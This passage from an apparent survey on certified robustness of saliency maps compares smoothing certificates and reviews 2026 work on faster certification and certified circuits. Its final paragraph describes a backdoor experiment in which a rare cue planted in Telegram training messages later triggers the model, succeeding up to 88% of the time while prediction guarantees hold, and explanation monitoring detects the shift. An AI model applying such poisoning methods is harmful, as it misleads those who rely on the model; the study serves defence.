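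| Uniform smoothing (Wang and Kong), corrected | Cosine similarity of at least 0.9 | L2 | At most 0.07 on MNIST with r = 3.5 | Certain for the exact average | 100,000 maps | Any with a bounded attribution |
| Pixel vote (Anani and colleagues) | Majority label of each certified pixel | L2 | 0.10 on ImageNet | 99.9% | 100 maps | Any |
| Trust region (Dhurandhar and colleagues) | Fidelity of one fixed explanation | L-infinity | Found separately for each explanation | Estimated probability | Up to 100,000 queries | Any |

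Smoothing has its greatest advantage on large networks. Dividing one by the number of neurons gives a rough estimate of a linear region's radius, which was about 0.00000025 for the Caltech-256 network. Levine and colleagues used a radius of 0.03 for ImageNet, about 100,000 times as large, although their certificate allows much of the map to change.

Even so, the smoothing radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every colour value of an ImageNet photograph by one brightness step moves it by 1.52 in the L2 norm, which is 15 times the radius of the pixel vote. To compare that radius with an L-infinity one, we divide it by the square root of the number of colour values, which gives 0.00026, or about a fifteenth of a brightness step.

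### Work from 2026

Several recent projects try to make smoothing faster or apply it to other kinds of explanation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying labels for 50,000 ImageNet photographs takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, with up to 100,000 noisy copies per photograph. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrates the predictions so that the radii are valid with high probability. An equivalent for saliency maps would have to predict a vote for every pixel.

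*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) develops certifiably robust attributions for the random subspace method, which combines a model's predictions on random subsets of the features. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies smoothing to circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a particular concept. Researchers usually find a circuit using a set of example inputs, and a different set can produce a different circuit. The method certifies which components stay in or out of the circuit under a limited number of edits to that set.

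*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) addresses tampering with the training data, which none of the certificates in the table covers. In its experiment, an attacker planted a rare cue in some of the Telegram messages used for training, then added the cue to other messages once the model was in use. The attack succeeded up to 88% of the time, while a statistical guarantee on the model's predictions still held at its 90% target. But the model's average attributions shifted towards the cue, and the size of the shift correlated with the attack's success (0.79). The paper's certificate monitors explanations across a whole dataset, so it can reveal that a model has begun relying on something new, but it does not guarantee the explanation of any single input.
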